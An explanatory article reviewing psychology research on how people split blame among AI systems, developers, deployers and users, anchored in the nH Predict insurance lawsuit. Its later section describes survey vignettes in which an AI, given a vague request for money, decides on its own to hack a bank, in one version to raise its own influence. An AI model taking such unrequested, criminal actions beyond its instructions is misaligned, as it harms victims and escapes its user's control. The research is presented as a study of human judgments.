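# How people split blame between AI systems and their developers after harmful errors

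## What blame is and who can receive it

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes a mistake that hurts someone, those involved usually include the company that built the system (its developer), the organisation that put it into use (its deployer), a person who relied on its output, and the system itself. One firm can be both developer and deployer. Psychologists and experimental philosophers (philosophers who test intuitions with surveys) study how people divide blame among these parties. In this research, blame means a judgment that an agent is at fault for a harm, based on what it did, intended, could foresee and could have prevented.

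### The nH Predict lawsuit

A class action before a federal court in Minnesota involves nearly all of these parties. The insurer UnitedHealthcare sells Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run alternative to the public Medicare programme. After a hospital stay, many members move to a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, and the insurer decides how long it will pay. nH Predict, software developed by a company called naviHealth, forecasts how long a patient will need to stay. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients and produces a target discharge date. UnitedHealth Group, the insurer's parent, bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion, so the developer and deployer now belong to the same corporate group. In a parallel suit, *Barrows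 et al v. Humana Inc* (2024), the deployer is a separate insurer, and the plaintiffs accuse it of setting its targets together with naviHealth.

The lead plaintiff in Minnesota is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for his nursing-home care from 1 to 20 July, then stopped, saying that more inpatient days were not medically necessary. His physical therapist's notes still recorded paralysis and weakness. The insurer rejected the family's appeals, and the family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died in July 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the company let the forecast replace doctors' judgment, told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from the forecast.

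The plaintiffs' most quoted allegation is that the company knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate, but the support for that figure is weak. They derive it from the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed, and they plead it "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but have not yet proved it. Patients who appeal are not a random sample and probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The companion figure, that only 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, comes from a study of a different insurance market. The health-insurance critic Wendell Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that about 12 per cent of refused prior authorisations in Medicare Advantage were appealed in 2023, and that more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. That record is still troubling, but it covers the whole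 market and every kind of care, so it doesn't measure this tool's error rate.

The company's lawyers state in the parties' joint *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that physician medical directors, not AI, made the decisions, and that the plaintiffs have sued the wrong party. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) adds other defences, including that the patients' own negligence or fault contributed to any injury, that third parties contributed too, and that the patients failed to limit their losses. Defence lawyers routinely plead such points, so they are weak evidence of the company's strategy, but they show how many parties can be blamed for a single denial of coverage.

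In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, leaving breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith that comes with a contract. Both depend on whether the company kept the insurance policy's promise that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care, as quoted in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to produce internal documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. A May order required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, but on 1 September Elkins extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others, according to the US District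 Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, contains no ruling on whether physicians or the software decided the claims.

Seven kinds of party could attract blame in such a case. The grounds in the table are ones a critic might raise, not findings.

| Possible target | In the nH Predict case | A critic's ground for blame |
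|---|---|---|
| System | nH Predict | Its forecast was too short |
| Developer | naviHealth | It built a tool that neglects individual circumstances |
| Programmers | naviHealth's technical staff | They chose the data and the method |
| Deployer | UnitedHealthcare | It tied coverage to the forecast |
| User | Nurses and physicians who review claims | They followed the forecast against the medical record |
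| Regulator | The federal agency that runs Medicare | It let insurers use such tools without enough checks |
| Victim | Lokken and the other patients | They did not exhaust their appeals or limit their losses |

People can blame more parties than a court can hold liable. The plaintiffs sued only companies, apart from fifty unidentified defendants.

### Cause, blame, punishment and legal fault

Causal responsibility is the degree to which people judge that someone or something brought about an outcome, regardless of fault. A storm can have a high degree of causal responsibility. Blame adds the judgment of fault. Punishment is the act of imposing a penalty in response. Legal fault is the share of a harm that a court assigns to a party that can be sued. The court uses that share to calculate damages.

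Causation, blame, punishment and legal fault can fall on different parties in the same case. Suppose the plaintiffs are right about how the insurer ran its reviews. A nurse reads a file, sees that the patient cannot yet walk, and ends coverage on the predicted day anyway, because colleagues who did otherwise lost their jobs. The nurse's decision is a direct cause of the loss. Many people would blame the nurse a little and the managers who set the target much more. But the employer punishes reviewers who grant extra days. The nurse has no legal fault, because nobody has sued the nurse. The software has none either, because it cannot be a defendant, however much of the outcome people trace to it.

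The February 2025 ruling also separates blame from law. Insurance bad faith is closer than any contract claim to what an angry family means by blame, and negligence is nearly as close. Both were among the claims Tunheim dismissed, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025). The bad-faith claim failed because federal Medicare law displaces state law on the same subject, which has nothing to do with how the company behaved. The contract claims can succeed if the company broke its promise, even without proof of a bad motive.

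Ordinary people also answer these questions differently, so the wording of a survey matters. Fiery Cushman (2008) found in *Crime and Punishment* that people judged how wrong an act was mostly by what the agent believed and wanted, but gave more weight to whether harm followed when judging blame and deserved punishment. A survey that asks how wrong an AI system's decision was may therefore give different results from one that asks how much blame the system deserves, without either being mistaken.

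### The Path Model of Blame

In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe describe blame as the end of a sequence of judgments in which each answer determines the next question.

1. The person notices that an event broke a norm. Otherwise there is nothing to blame anyone for.
2. The person asks whether an agent caused the event. If a storm did, the search for blame stops.
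3. The person judges whether the agent acted intentionally.
4. If the act was intentional, the person weighs the agent's reasons. A good reason lowers blame and a bad one raises it.
5. If the act was unintentional, the person asks whether the agent had a duty to prevent the event, and then whether the agent was able to. Substantial blame requires both.

Guglielmo and Malle (2017) tested the order by letting participants choose what to find out about a bad event. Participants tended to ask about cause first, then intention, then either reasons or preventability, and they kept to this order under time pressure. Other researchers have since tested the model with mock jurors. But the model was built for human wrongdoers, and each step is hard to apply to an AI system and its developer.

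Everyone accepts the norm that an insurer should pay for necessary care, but the two sides dispute whether Lokken still needed skilled nursing on 20 July 2022. Outside reviewers had difficulty with the same question in the case of another plaintiff, Glennette Kell. An independent review body found on 27 September 2023 that ending her nursing care was not appropriate, and on 10 October that the care was no longer necessary. The software raises a further doubt, because an inaccurate forecast, such as one that misses by three weeks, breaks a moral norm only when somebody acts on it.

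At the second step, the system's causal role depends on whether reviewers used the forecast as one item among many or simply followed it, which nobody outside the company yet knows. naviHealth is further back in the causal chain because it built the tool, but a forecast ends coverage only if an insurer attaches a rule to it. In the Path Model, people also look for an *agent* as the cause. Someone who regards nH Predict as an instrument, like a faulty thermometer, will look instead to the people behind it.

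Intention seems easy to judge for nH Predict, a statistical predictor with no aim of its own. It is harder to judge for a system that plans its own steps towards a goal, and harder still for the developer. The plaintiffs allege that the tool's creator specifically meant it to save insurers money, which is different from intending to deny necessary care. But people often judge a harm to be intentional when it was only a foreseen side effect. Joshua Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, described a company chairman who starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. Of the participants, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. When the side effect was a benefit, only 23 per cent said that he helped intentionally. If a developer foresaw wrongful denials and sold the tool regardless,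 people might likewise judge that it caused them intentionally.

People may see the developer's part in the harm as intentional or unintentional. If they see it as intentional, they weigh the developer's reasons, and will blame it less for "we wanted to cut waste" than for "we knew few patients would appeal". If they see it as unintentional, they ask whether the developer had a duty to prevent the harm and whether it was able to. A developer plausibly has a duty to test its product and warn its customers, but the duty to pay for care belongs to the insurer. The developer's ability to prevent the harm depends on what it knew about reversed denials and whether it could change how a customer used the forecast. Individual programmers may have known less and had no authority to stop a release.

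Both questions are stranger when asked about the AI system. Software probably cannot owe anyone a duty, and nH Predict could not examine a patient, notice its own error or refuse to answer. Anyone who accepts this should assign it almost no blame, even if they see it as a major cause. If participants still blame such a system, they may be crediting it with more of a mind than it has, meaning more ability to plan and think (agency) or to feel (experience), or their blame may not follow the path at all.

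### Alicke's culpable control model

Mark Alicke's *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (2000) gives a reason to take that last possibility seriously. In his model, people assess three kinds of control an agent had over a harm. Volitional behaviour control is whether the agent chose the act freely and knowingly. Causal control is how much of the outcome the act produced. Volitional outcome control is whether the agent wanted and foresaw the outcome. The nurse under threat of dismissal has causal control but little behaviour control. nH Predict has at most causal control. A developer can have a good deal of outcome control, while its causal control depends on somebody else's decisions.

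Alicke's account resembles the Path Model but puts the parts in a different order. He holds that people often react to an agent first, with dislike or anger, and then interpret the evidence about control to support that reaction. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Culpable Causation* (1992), participants read about a driver who sped home and hit another car. The driving was the same in both versions of the story, but participants were more likely to name the driver as the main cause when he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for them.

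Malle and colleagues accept that such bias occurs but doubt that blame normally works this way, partly because people who accuse others have to be ready to give grounds. The two views imply different judgments in AI cases. UnitedHealth Group earned about $32 billion from operations in 2023, and many people dislike health insurers. If Alicke is right, that dislike can lead people to see the company as more of a cause of a denial, even when the evidence about who decided stays the same. On a strict reading of the Path Model, a greedy motive should matter when people weigh reasons but not change their view of the cause. Researchers can test this by varying only the developer's motive, keeping the software and the harm the same, and asking about both cause and blame.

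### How researchers measure blame

Such a check would be a vignette experiment, the main method in this field. Participants read a short case and answer questions about it. The researchers write two or more versions that differ in one detail and randomly assign each participant to one. One group might read that a program recommended a discharge date and a nurse approved it, while another reads that the program ended coverage by itself. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups' average answers that is larger than chance would produce comes from that detail.

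Much then depends on the form of the question. A share measure makes participants divide 100 per cent of the blame among the parties. Separate ratings let them score each party on its own scale, so that one party's blame need not reduce another's. Suppose participants would give the company 80 points out of 100 and the nurse 40. In the version with the more independent program, they still give the company 80 and the nurse 40, but now give the program 40 as well. Separate ratings would show that nobody has let the company off. If the same people split blame in proportion to their ratings, each party's share is its rating divided by the sum of all the ratings:

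company's share without the program = 80 / (80 + 40) = 67 per cent

company's share with the program = 80 / (80 + 40 + 40) = 50 per cent

The company's share has dropped by 17 points although no participant blames it less. A share measure alone therefore cannot establish blame displacement, in which blaming one party more causes people to blame another less. It suits questions about how people would divide a fixed sum, such as damages. Separate ratings also have weaknesses, because nothing stops participants from giving everyone a high score, and a 40 for a program may not represent the same amount of blame as a 40 for a nurse.

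Neither format shows what people do when the harm is real. In a vignette, researchers supply the facts, including who decided what, whereas the parties in the Minnesota case have spent three years disputing who decided what. Participants are usually strangers to the victim, and a harsh rating has no consequences for them. A rating scale does not measure whether someone who gives an insurer 80 points would also appeal a denial, join a lawsuit or change plans.

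## Whether a machine is blamed like a person for the same error

Researchers can write a vignette that keeps the error the same and changes only whether a person or a machine makes it. If people hold both to the same standard, they should blame both equally. The Path Model seems to predict less blame for the machine, because software owes nobody a duty. Research teams have variously found that people blame machines less than humans, more than humans, or about the same. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the cases the teams chose.

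### The same act by a person, a company and a robot

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 participants in the United States a story in which Jarvis manages the fields of a potato farm and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that "can make its own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or does not. Then either a dry season leaves many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated wrongness and blame on separate seven-point scales.

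Participants judged the act about equally wrong whoever did it. The agent's knowledge affected blame far more than the type of agent did. Partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation in ratings a factor accounts for, was 0.22 for knowledge and 0.04 for agent type. Participants also ascribed similar knowledge and desire to the robot, the employee and the company. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might say a robot "knew" something only as a figure of speech, so they offered softer wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not favour these wordings for the robot.

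When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, and blamed those two about equally. They also blamed the robot less when it caused illness than when rain prevented the harm, the reverse of the usual pattern for humans. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there is real damage, people keep looking for a human to hold responsible. The difference in blame between the robot and the other two agents is fairly secure, but the reversal is less certain. It was barely statistically significant when the robot knew of the danger (p = 0.047) and not significant when the robot did not know (p = 0.078).

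Earlier experiments, which Stuart and Kneer review, had produced mixed results. Hong and Williams (2019) found that people blamed a human and an AI system equally for a racist parole decision. Liu and Du (2021) found that people blamed an automated driver more than a human one. Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019) found that people usually faulted the AI system less than the human. Later studies have also found that people are willing to blame machines, including *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of autonomous weapons in the United States, Japan and Germany.

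### Blame for whoever broke the norm

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) varied both the type of agent, human or machine, and whether the agent broke a norm of the situation, which a simple comparison of humans and machines leaves out. Its three studies, with 628 participants in total, used cases from automated driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each act autonomously.

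In the first two studies, participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than those that did not, and the difference was no larger for humans than for machines. By this pattern, a diagnostic program that misreads a scan would get more blame than a doctor who follows the correct procedure, while a doctor who ignores the program's correct reading would get more blame than the program. In the third study, blaming one agent more went with blaming the other less, whichever of them was human. This result deserves more weight than a comparison of one robot with one person, because it held in several fields and the researchers separated the agent's behavior from whether it was a human or a machine.

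It also agrees with much older data. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars with two drivers, a primary one who steers and a secondary one who watches and can override. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one type of case, the primary driver holds a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly swerves into a pedestrian. In Study 1, run in September 2017, 786 participants rated each driver separately for blame and causal responsibility on 100-point scales. Making the error added 64 points to a driver's rating, while being human added 2, a difference that was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

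Experiments on chains of events suggest why conduct matters so much. People usually treat the latest event in a chain as more of a cause than earlier ones. But Reuter and colleagues (2014) found that this preference almost vanishes when only the earlier agent did something wrong. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reviews their work.

Two cautions apply to the idea that people judge humans and machines by a single standard. First, the compensatory pattern in the third study counts as blame displacement only if participants rated each agent separately. Second, people can assign blame in the same way while expecting different conduct from humans and machines. Malle and colleagues (2015) asked participants about a runaway trolley that would kill several people unless someone diverted it towards one person. Stuart and Kneer report that participants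 thought diverting it was less wrong for a robot than for a human, and blamed the robot more for not diverting it. Participants seem to have thought that only the robot clearly fell short by not acting, even though the human did the same.

### When both the human and the machine err

Awad and colleagues found a clear difference between humans and machines in another type of case, where both drivers make a mistake. The primary driver stays on a course that will kill a pedestrian, and the secondary driver fails to intervene. The Uber crash of March 2018 had this structure because neither the automated system nor the backup driver braked in time to save the pedestrian. In all five studies, participants gave the human a higher rating than the machine, but the size of the gap varied widely.

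| Study | What participants read | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both drivers fail to avoid a pedestrian | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | The same, with single-driver cars for comparison | 382 in the shared-control groups | 17.5 |
| 3 | Both fail to swerve from five pedestrians towards one | 389 in the shared-control groups | 3.6 |
| 4 | A realistic newspaper report of a crash | 375 | 10.7 |
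| 5 | The same kind of report, shown to a national US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The gap arose mainly because the machine's rating fell. In Study 2, a machine driving alone was rated 75.6, a machine driving while a human watched was rated 59.5, and a machine watching a human drive was rated 48.5. Participants rated the machine and the human separately, so the drop cannot be explained by their having to divide a fixed total between the two. They judged a machine's failure less harshly when a human had also failed.

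Awad and colleagues warn that juries may therefore put too little pressure on car makers. Their own data weaken that warning, because the gap shrank from 10.7 points in Study 4 to 2.6 among a cross-section of Americans given the same kind of newspaper report. The ratings for the machine also combine those of the car and its maker, so the results cannot show whether people would excuse the car but still blame the company.

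A difference of 2.6 points is too small for most experiments to detect, which affects how to read the equal treatment that Meier and colleagues found. Their studies averaged about 209 participants. The standard error in Awad and colleagues' national study, a measure of how far chance could move the result, was 0.86 points. If ratings varied equally in both projects and the designs were similar, the standard error with 209 participants would be:

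0.86 × √(2,000 / 209) ≈ 2.7 points

A study of that size would easily detect a gap of 17 points but would usually miss one of 2 or 3. The evidence against a large general bias is therefore stronger than the evidence that people blame machines and humans exactly equally.

More recent work extends the pattern from cars to offices. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. In the scenarios, a two-member team at a bank makes a harmful mistake over a loan, such as rejecting applicants in a discriminatory way, and it is unclear which member caused it. Participants held the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI system than when it was a second human. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the human. The researchers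 did not preregister the studies (publish their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance), but the effect appeared in all four.

Whether one party or both erred explains much of the conflict between these findings. Awad and colleagues varied this in one experiment with the same participants, and the gap in blame between human and machine appeared only when both were at fault. But the number of parties at fault cannot explain why Stuart and Kneer's participants were lenient towards a robot that acted alone.

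### Supervisors and tools

The studies also differ in whether the human supervises the machine or acts independently of it. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments, with 780 participants, that tested the effect of supervision directly. In the scenario, an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency wrongly gives one a low priority, and the patient dies. In one version a nurse has to approve each decision (in the loop). In another the nurse steps in only when necessary (on the loop), and in a third the nurse has no control once the system is running (out of the loop).

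In the first experiment, 260 participants rated the AI system's moral responsibility effectively the same in all three versions. They rated the nurse similarly for approving and for monitoring, but the ratings for both roles differed from those for having no control by more than 1.39 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. Because supervision changed only how people judged the human, a gap between the ratings of a machine and its supervisor may have little to do with how people judge machines.

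Supervisors can also be blamed in ways that look unfair. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues found that people blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably avoid. A driver who has been watching a car steer itself often has trouble taking over suddenly. Participants seem to have given more weight to the driver's duty to prevent harm than to the driver's ability to prevent it, although the Path Model requires both.

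At the other extreme, some machines only give advice. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, wrote stories about an AI assistant that warns a driver of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Their 746 participants rated from −100 to 100 how much they agreed that the driver and the assistant were each responsible. After a crash, the assistant's rating was 47 points higher when it was active than when it was inactive, and the driver's was 28 points lower. The active assistant was still rated 68 points below the driver. Whether it spoke or vibrated the wheel made no difference.

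Participants agreed in every version that the assistant was a tool. In a follow-up with 194 participants, the researchers removed the AI label from the warning device, and its responsibility rating no longer rose when it was active. The label therefore seems to be enough to make people treat a tool as partly responsible. The evidence that the label also reduces the driver's responsibility is weaker. With the ordinary device, the driver's rating still fell by 17 points. That drop was not significant in the main analysis, but the samples were too small to distinguish it from the 28-point drop with the AI label.

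Participants may also have used "responsible" to mean something weaker than "at fault". When the driver avoided the crash, they rated an active assistant 137 points higher than an inactive one and about the same as the driver. A warning that works helps to cause the good result, and participants could acknowledge that without seeing the device as a moral agent. This interpretation would also explain some of the 47 points after a crash.

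### What the machine is compared with

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, reached the opposite conclusion from the shared-car studies. They described crashes with only one driver, and each participant read about either human drivers or automated ones. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed automated drivers more overall than human drivers for the same mistakes, although the result for simple situations in the second study was inconclusive.

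The difficulty of the situation affected blame much more than the type of driver did. In the second study, average blame was about 73 points out of 100 for simple situations, 61 for unfamiliar ones and 47 for complex ones. People blamed both human and machine drivers less in harder situations, which fits the idea that they assign blame to both in the same way.

Franklin and colleagues considered several explanations for the extra blame. Participants thought a mistake more likely from the automated driver, which counts against the idea that they had expected more of it and were more disappointed. Sharing responsibility with designers and manufacturers should have reduced the machine's blame. Participants also saw the machine as more of a cause, but that leaves unexplained why they saw it that way. The researchers left open the possibility that people hold machine drivers to a higher standard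 even while expecting them to fall short of it. People would then see the same mistake as a worse breach when a machine made it, as with the robot at the trolley switch.

Whether people judge one party or two may also matter. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a set of experiments on blame for owners and the agents they own, raises the possibility that people who judge two parties together compare them, while people who see only one may blame it more because there is no one else to blame. This fits Awad and colleagues' second study, where the machine driving alone received a high score of 75.6. By their regression estimates, a human primary driver who shared the car with a machine scored about 75, so the machine was no longer blamed less than a human when it had no human partner.

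But people don't always blame a machine more when it is the only driver or agent they rate. Stuart and Kneer also showed each participant only one Jarvis, and participants still blamed the robot less than the person when people fell ill. Their story differs from a car crash in two ways that could matter. The robot chooses to run a risk instead of making a driving mistake, and it works for a farming company that readers can blame. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people often blame artificial agents less than humans, but self-driving cars more. In November 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* still said that whether machines get more or less blame than people depends on the comparison. To settle how much the format matters, researchers would have to show everyone the same crash but ask some people to rate one driver and others to rate two. The studies by Franklin and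 by Awad can't settle this because they differ in too many other ways.

### Credit and blame in four countries

Most of these participants lived in the United States. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, reports one experiment run in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore between July and September 2023, with a final sample of 1,802 participants. In the scenario, a character called Robin publishes a blog post after only skimming it. Robin wrote the post by hand, produced it with a standard large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, or produced it with a personalised LLM that had extra training on Robin's own writing. The post contains either useful information or harmful disinformation.

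Participants rated only Robin, from 0 to 100. The study therefore measures whether using AI changes the user's blame or credit, and does not measure how much people would blame the model. The table shows how much Robin's rating changed when Robin used AI instead of writing by hand.

| Country | Blame, standard LLM | Blame, personalised LLM | Credit, standard LLM | Credit, personalised LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
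| United Kingdom | +11.4 | +13.2 | −18.5 | −4.2 |
| United States | +5.5 | +2.7 | −24.7 | −7.2 |
| China | −3.1 | +2.2 | −11.8 | −6.7 |

In all three countries, Robin received less credit for a good result when using a standard model, but no less blame for a bad one. The losses of credit with a personalised model were not statistically significant. A person who relies on an LLM thus seems to lose some praise for good results while remaining fully responsible for bad ones. Longin and colleagues found a related imbalance in how people judged the machine, as participants assigned their assistant far more responsibility when a crash was avoided than when one happened.

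Only British participants clearly blamed Robin more for using AI. This alone does not show that they are stricter about it than Americans, because the increase can be significant in one country and not in another without a real difference between the two. For a standard LLM, the British and American increases differ by 5.9 points. The test statistics that Earp and colleagues report imply a standard error of about 3.9 points for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence for a difference is stronger for the personalised model, at 10.5 points with a similar standard error. The evidence that Britain and China differ is also stronger, at 14.5 points for the standard model.

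Chinese participants also seemed to respond differently to personalisation. They blamed Robin about 5 points more for using the personalised model than the standard one, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for experience with LLMs and attitudes to technology. Participants in the other three countries gave Robin more credit for using a personalised model, but in China the increase was small and not significant. In Singapore, a programming error made the group in which Robin wrote by hand unusable, so the study cannot show whether using AI at all changed how much participants there blamed Robin.

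The comparison between countries was exploratory, and the researchers recruited participants through one survey service in Britain and the United States, another in China and a third in Singapore. They excluded about 30 per cent of British participants, mostly for failing a comprehension check, but about 10 per cent of Chinese participants. This difference in exclusions could explain part of the contrast between the British and Chinese results.

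## How perceived autonomy moves blame among the AI, the user and the developer

In the hospital experiment, removing the nurse's control over the AI system changed how people judged the nurse but barely changed how they judged the AI. In other studies, changing what the system decides for itself greatly changed how much people blamed it. Both changes alter perceived autonomy, which is how far people think a system chose its own goals or means without outside control.

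### Means, goals and supervision

Suppose a dental clinic with too many empty appointments uses an AI system. If the manager tells the system to phone everyone on the waiting list and it does, it has chosen neither the goal nor the means. If the manager asks only for a full schedule and the system decides to send patients false warnings about their gums, it has chosen the means. If it does this without anyone asking for a full schedule, it has chosen the goal too. Supervision can vary separately, since in each case a receptionist might approve every message, check a few, or learn about them only when patients complain.

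*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, which is what a system is able to do. It defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. For example, a highly capable system has little autonomy if it must wait for approval at every step, while a crude spam filter has a lot if it deletes messages that nobody reviews.

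Autonomy also differs from having a mind. Someone can think that a trading program picks its own trades without believing that it understands or feels anything. The two overlap when "mind" refers to the ability to plan, because a system that chooses how to reach its goal will usually seem to plan.

Alicke's culpable control model suggests that autonomy affects blame, because an agent that chose freely had more control over its behaviour. The model doesn't specify which part of autonomy matters most.

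### Who chose to hack the bank

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado varied the choice of means and goals in the five experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), with participants from the United Kingdom and the United States. In every story, somebody hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how able it was to foresee the loss. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party.

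The 50 participants in Study 1 judged a scenario in which a user, Henry Brown, asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system considers various options and decides by itself to hack a bank. Average blame was 78 for the AI and 45 for Brown. Of the participants' explanations for their ratings, 26 per cent referred to intent or foresight, 20 per cent to autonomy and 18 per cent to a broken norm. Only 6 per cent referred to capability, which suggests that the system's ability to hack a bank mattered less to them than its decision to do so.

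Study 2 divided about 160 participants among three versions. In the first, Brown is "a malicious user" who tells the AI to get money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. Average blame was 87 for Brown and 47 for the AI. In the second, as in Study 1, Brown asks only for money and the AI chooses how to get it. Blame for the AI rose to 74 and blame for Brown fell to 50.

In the third version, the AI also chooses the goal. Brown only tells it about his political ideas and his hope of funding a campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence, so it robs the bank. Blame hardly changed, at 73 for the AI and 49 for Brown.

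Between the first two versions, the AI gains autonomy, but Brown also changes from a thief into someone who makes a careless request. The 37-point drop in his blame therefore mainly shows that people blame a man less when he has not asked for a crime. The 27-point rise in the AI's blame is better evidence about autonomy, because the AI carries out the same hack both times. Even so, part of the rise may come from the lack of a guilty human, since Meier and colleagues found that more blame for one agent went with less blame for the other. A cleaner experiment would keep Brown malicious throughout. He would dictate the method in one version, and in the other he would ask the AI to steal from the bank and let it work out how.

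The lack of a further rise in the third version is surprising, because the AI there has both more freedom and a worse motive. The two groups had 56 and 52 participants, so the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points. That is small enough to rule out a second jump like the first, but not a modest increase. Possibly, once a system has chosen a crime on its own, people see enough choice to blame it, and who set the original goal no longer matters much.

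Brown's 49 points in that version are harder to explain, because he asked for nothing and did nothing wrong. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, was 35 points, so some participants must have blamed him heavily and others hardly at all. Some may have suspected him because the theft matched his wish for money. Others may have assumed that anyone who uses such a system is responsible for what it does.

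### Swapping the human and the AI

Study 3, with another 160 participants, reversed the roles. In one version, a rogue AI system tells Brown to infiltrate the accounts and he does it without help. In the other, it tells him only to "generate money quickly", and Brown decides to hack the bank. The table shows the results beside those of Study 2.

| Who chose the hack | Who carried it out | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
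|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | AI | 87 | 47 |
| AI, after Brown's vague request | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI, pursuing its own goal | AI | 49 | 73 |
| AI | Brown | 87 | 57 |
| Brown, after the AI's vague request | Brown | 94 | 26 |

Brown gets 87 points of blame when he carries out an order to hack the bank, while an AI that carries out the same order gets 47. When each chooses the hack for itself, Brown gets 94 and the AI gets 74. The freedom to choose thus added 27 points for the AI but only 7 for Brown, who had little room to rise because he was already close to the top of the scale. The pattern also makes sense if people take a human's autonomy for granted. Readers don't need to be told that a man can refuse a criminal order, but they may assume that an AI system had to obey unless the story makes clear that it had a choice.

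Blame was similarly uneven when the request was vague. Brown got 50 points for asking an AI to generate money quickly, and the AI got 26 for asking the same of him. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants may assume humans keep ultimate control over AI, although their study did not measure perceived control. If so, participants would expect Brown to monitor the AI after making his request, but would not expect the AI to monitor him.

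Carro and Lagnado recruited the samples for the two studies separately, which weakens the comparison. The average age was 38 in Study 2 and 45 in Study 3, and the groups may also have differed in other ways. Such differences probably can't explain gaps as large as 20 to 40 points. The same problem is more serious in the next experiment, where the key differences are smaller.

### Adding a negligent developer

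Study 4 added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer knows from its own security tests that the system can identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but releases it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the hack, the developer has failed to test the system to the technical standard of the time, and experts say proper tests could have predicted the failure.

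| Version | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown chose the hack, no developer mentioned (Study 2) | 87 | 47 | not rated |
| Brown chose the hack, developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI chose the hack, no developer mentioned (Study 2) | 50 | 74 | not rated |
| AI chose the hack, developer did not test properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

In the published paper, the main results paragraph for Study 4 repeats the one for Study 5, which concerns different parties. The correct statistics are in the appendix. The discussion also reports that participants judged the AI "significantly more blameworthy" when it chose the hack, but does not specify the comparison. According to the appendix, they blamed the AI significantly more than Brown but significantly less than the developer.

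Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a developer reduces people's judgments of the human user but not of the AI. When the user, Brown, ordered the hack, his blame did not fall. When the AI chose it, his blame fell by 13 points, which was barely significant (p = 0.044), and the AI's fell by 5 points, which was not significant. But the interaction between party and version, which directly tests whether the two drops differ, was not significant for blame.

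The baseline also matters. The Study 2 story includes Brown's plan to fund a political campaign, which the Study 4 story leaves out. Study 1 has no campaign either, and apart from the added paragraph about the developer and Brown's lack of supervision, its text matches the Study 4 version in which the AI chooses. The two baselines give different results:

drop from Study 2: Brown 49.7 − 36.4 = 13.3 points; AI 73.8 − 68.5 = 5.3 points

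drop from Study 1: Brown 45.0 − 36.4 = 8.6 points; AI 78.4 − 68.5 = 9.9 points

Based on the reported standard deviations, the drop in Brown's blame from Study 1 would not be significant (p ≈ 0.17), while the drop in the AI's blame narrowly would be (p ≈ 0.04), which reverses the published pattern. The safest reading is that blame for both the user and the AI may fall a little when the story includes a negligent developer, but these samples are too small to show which falls more.

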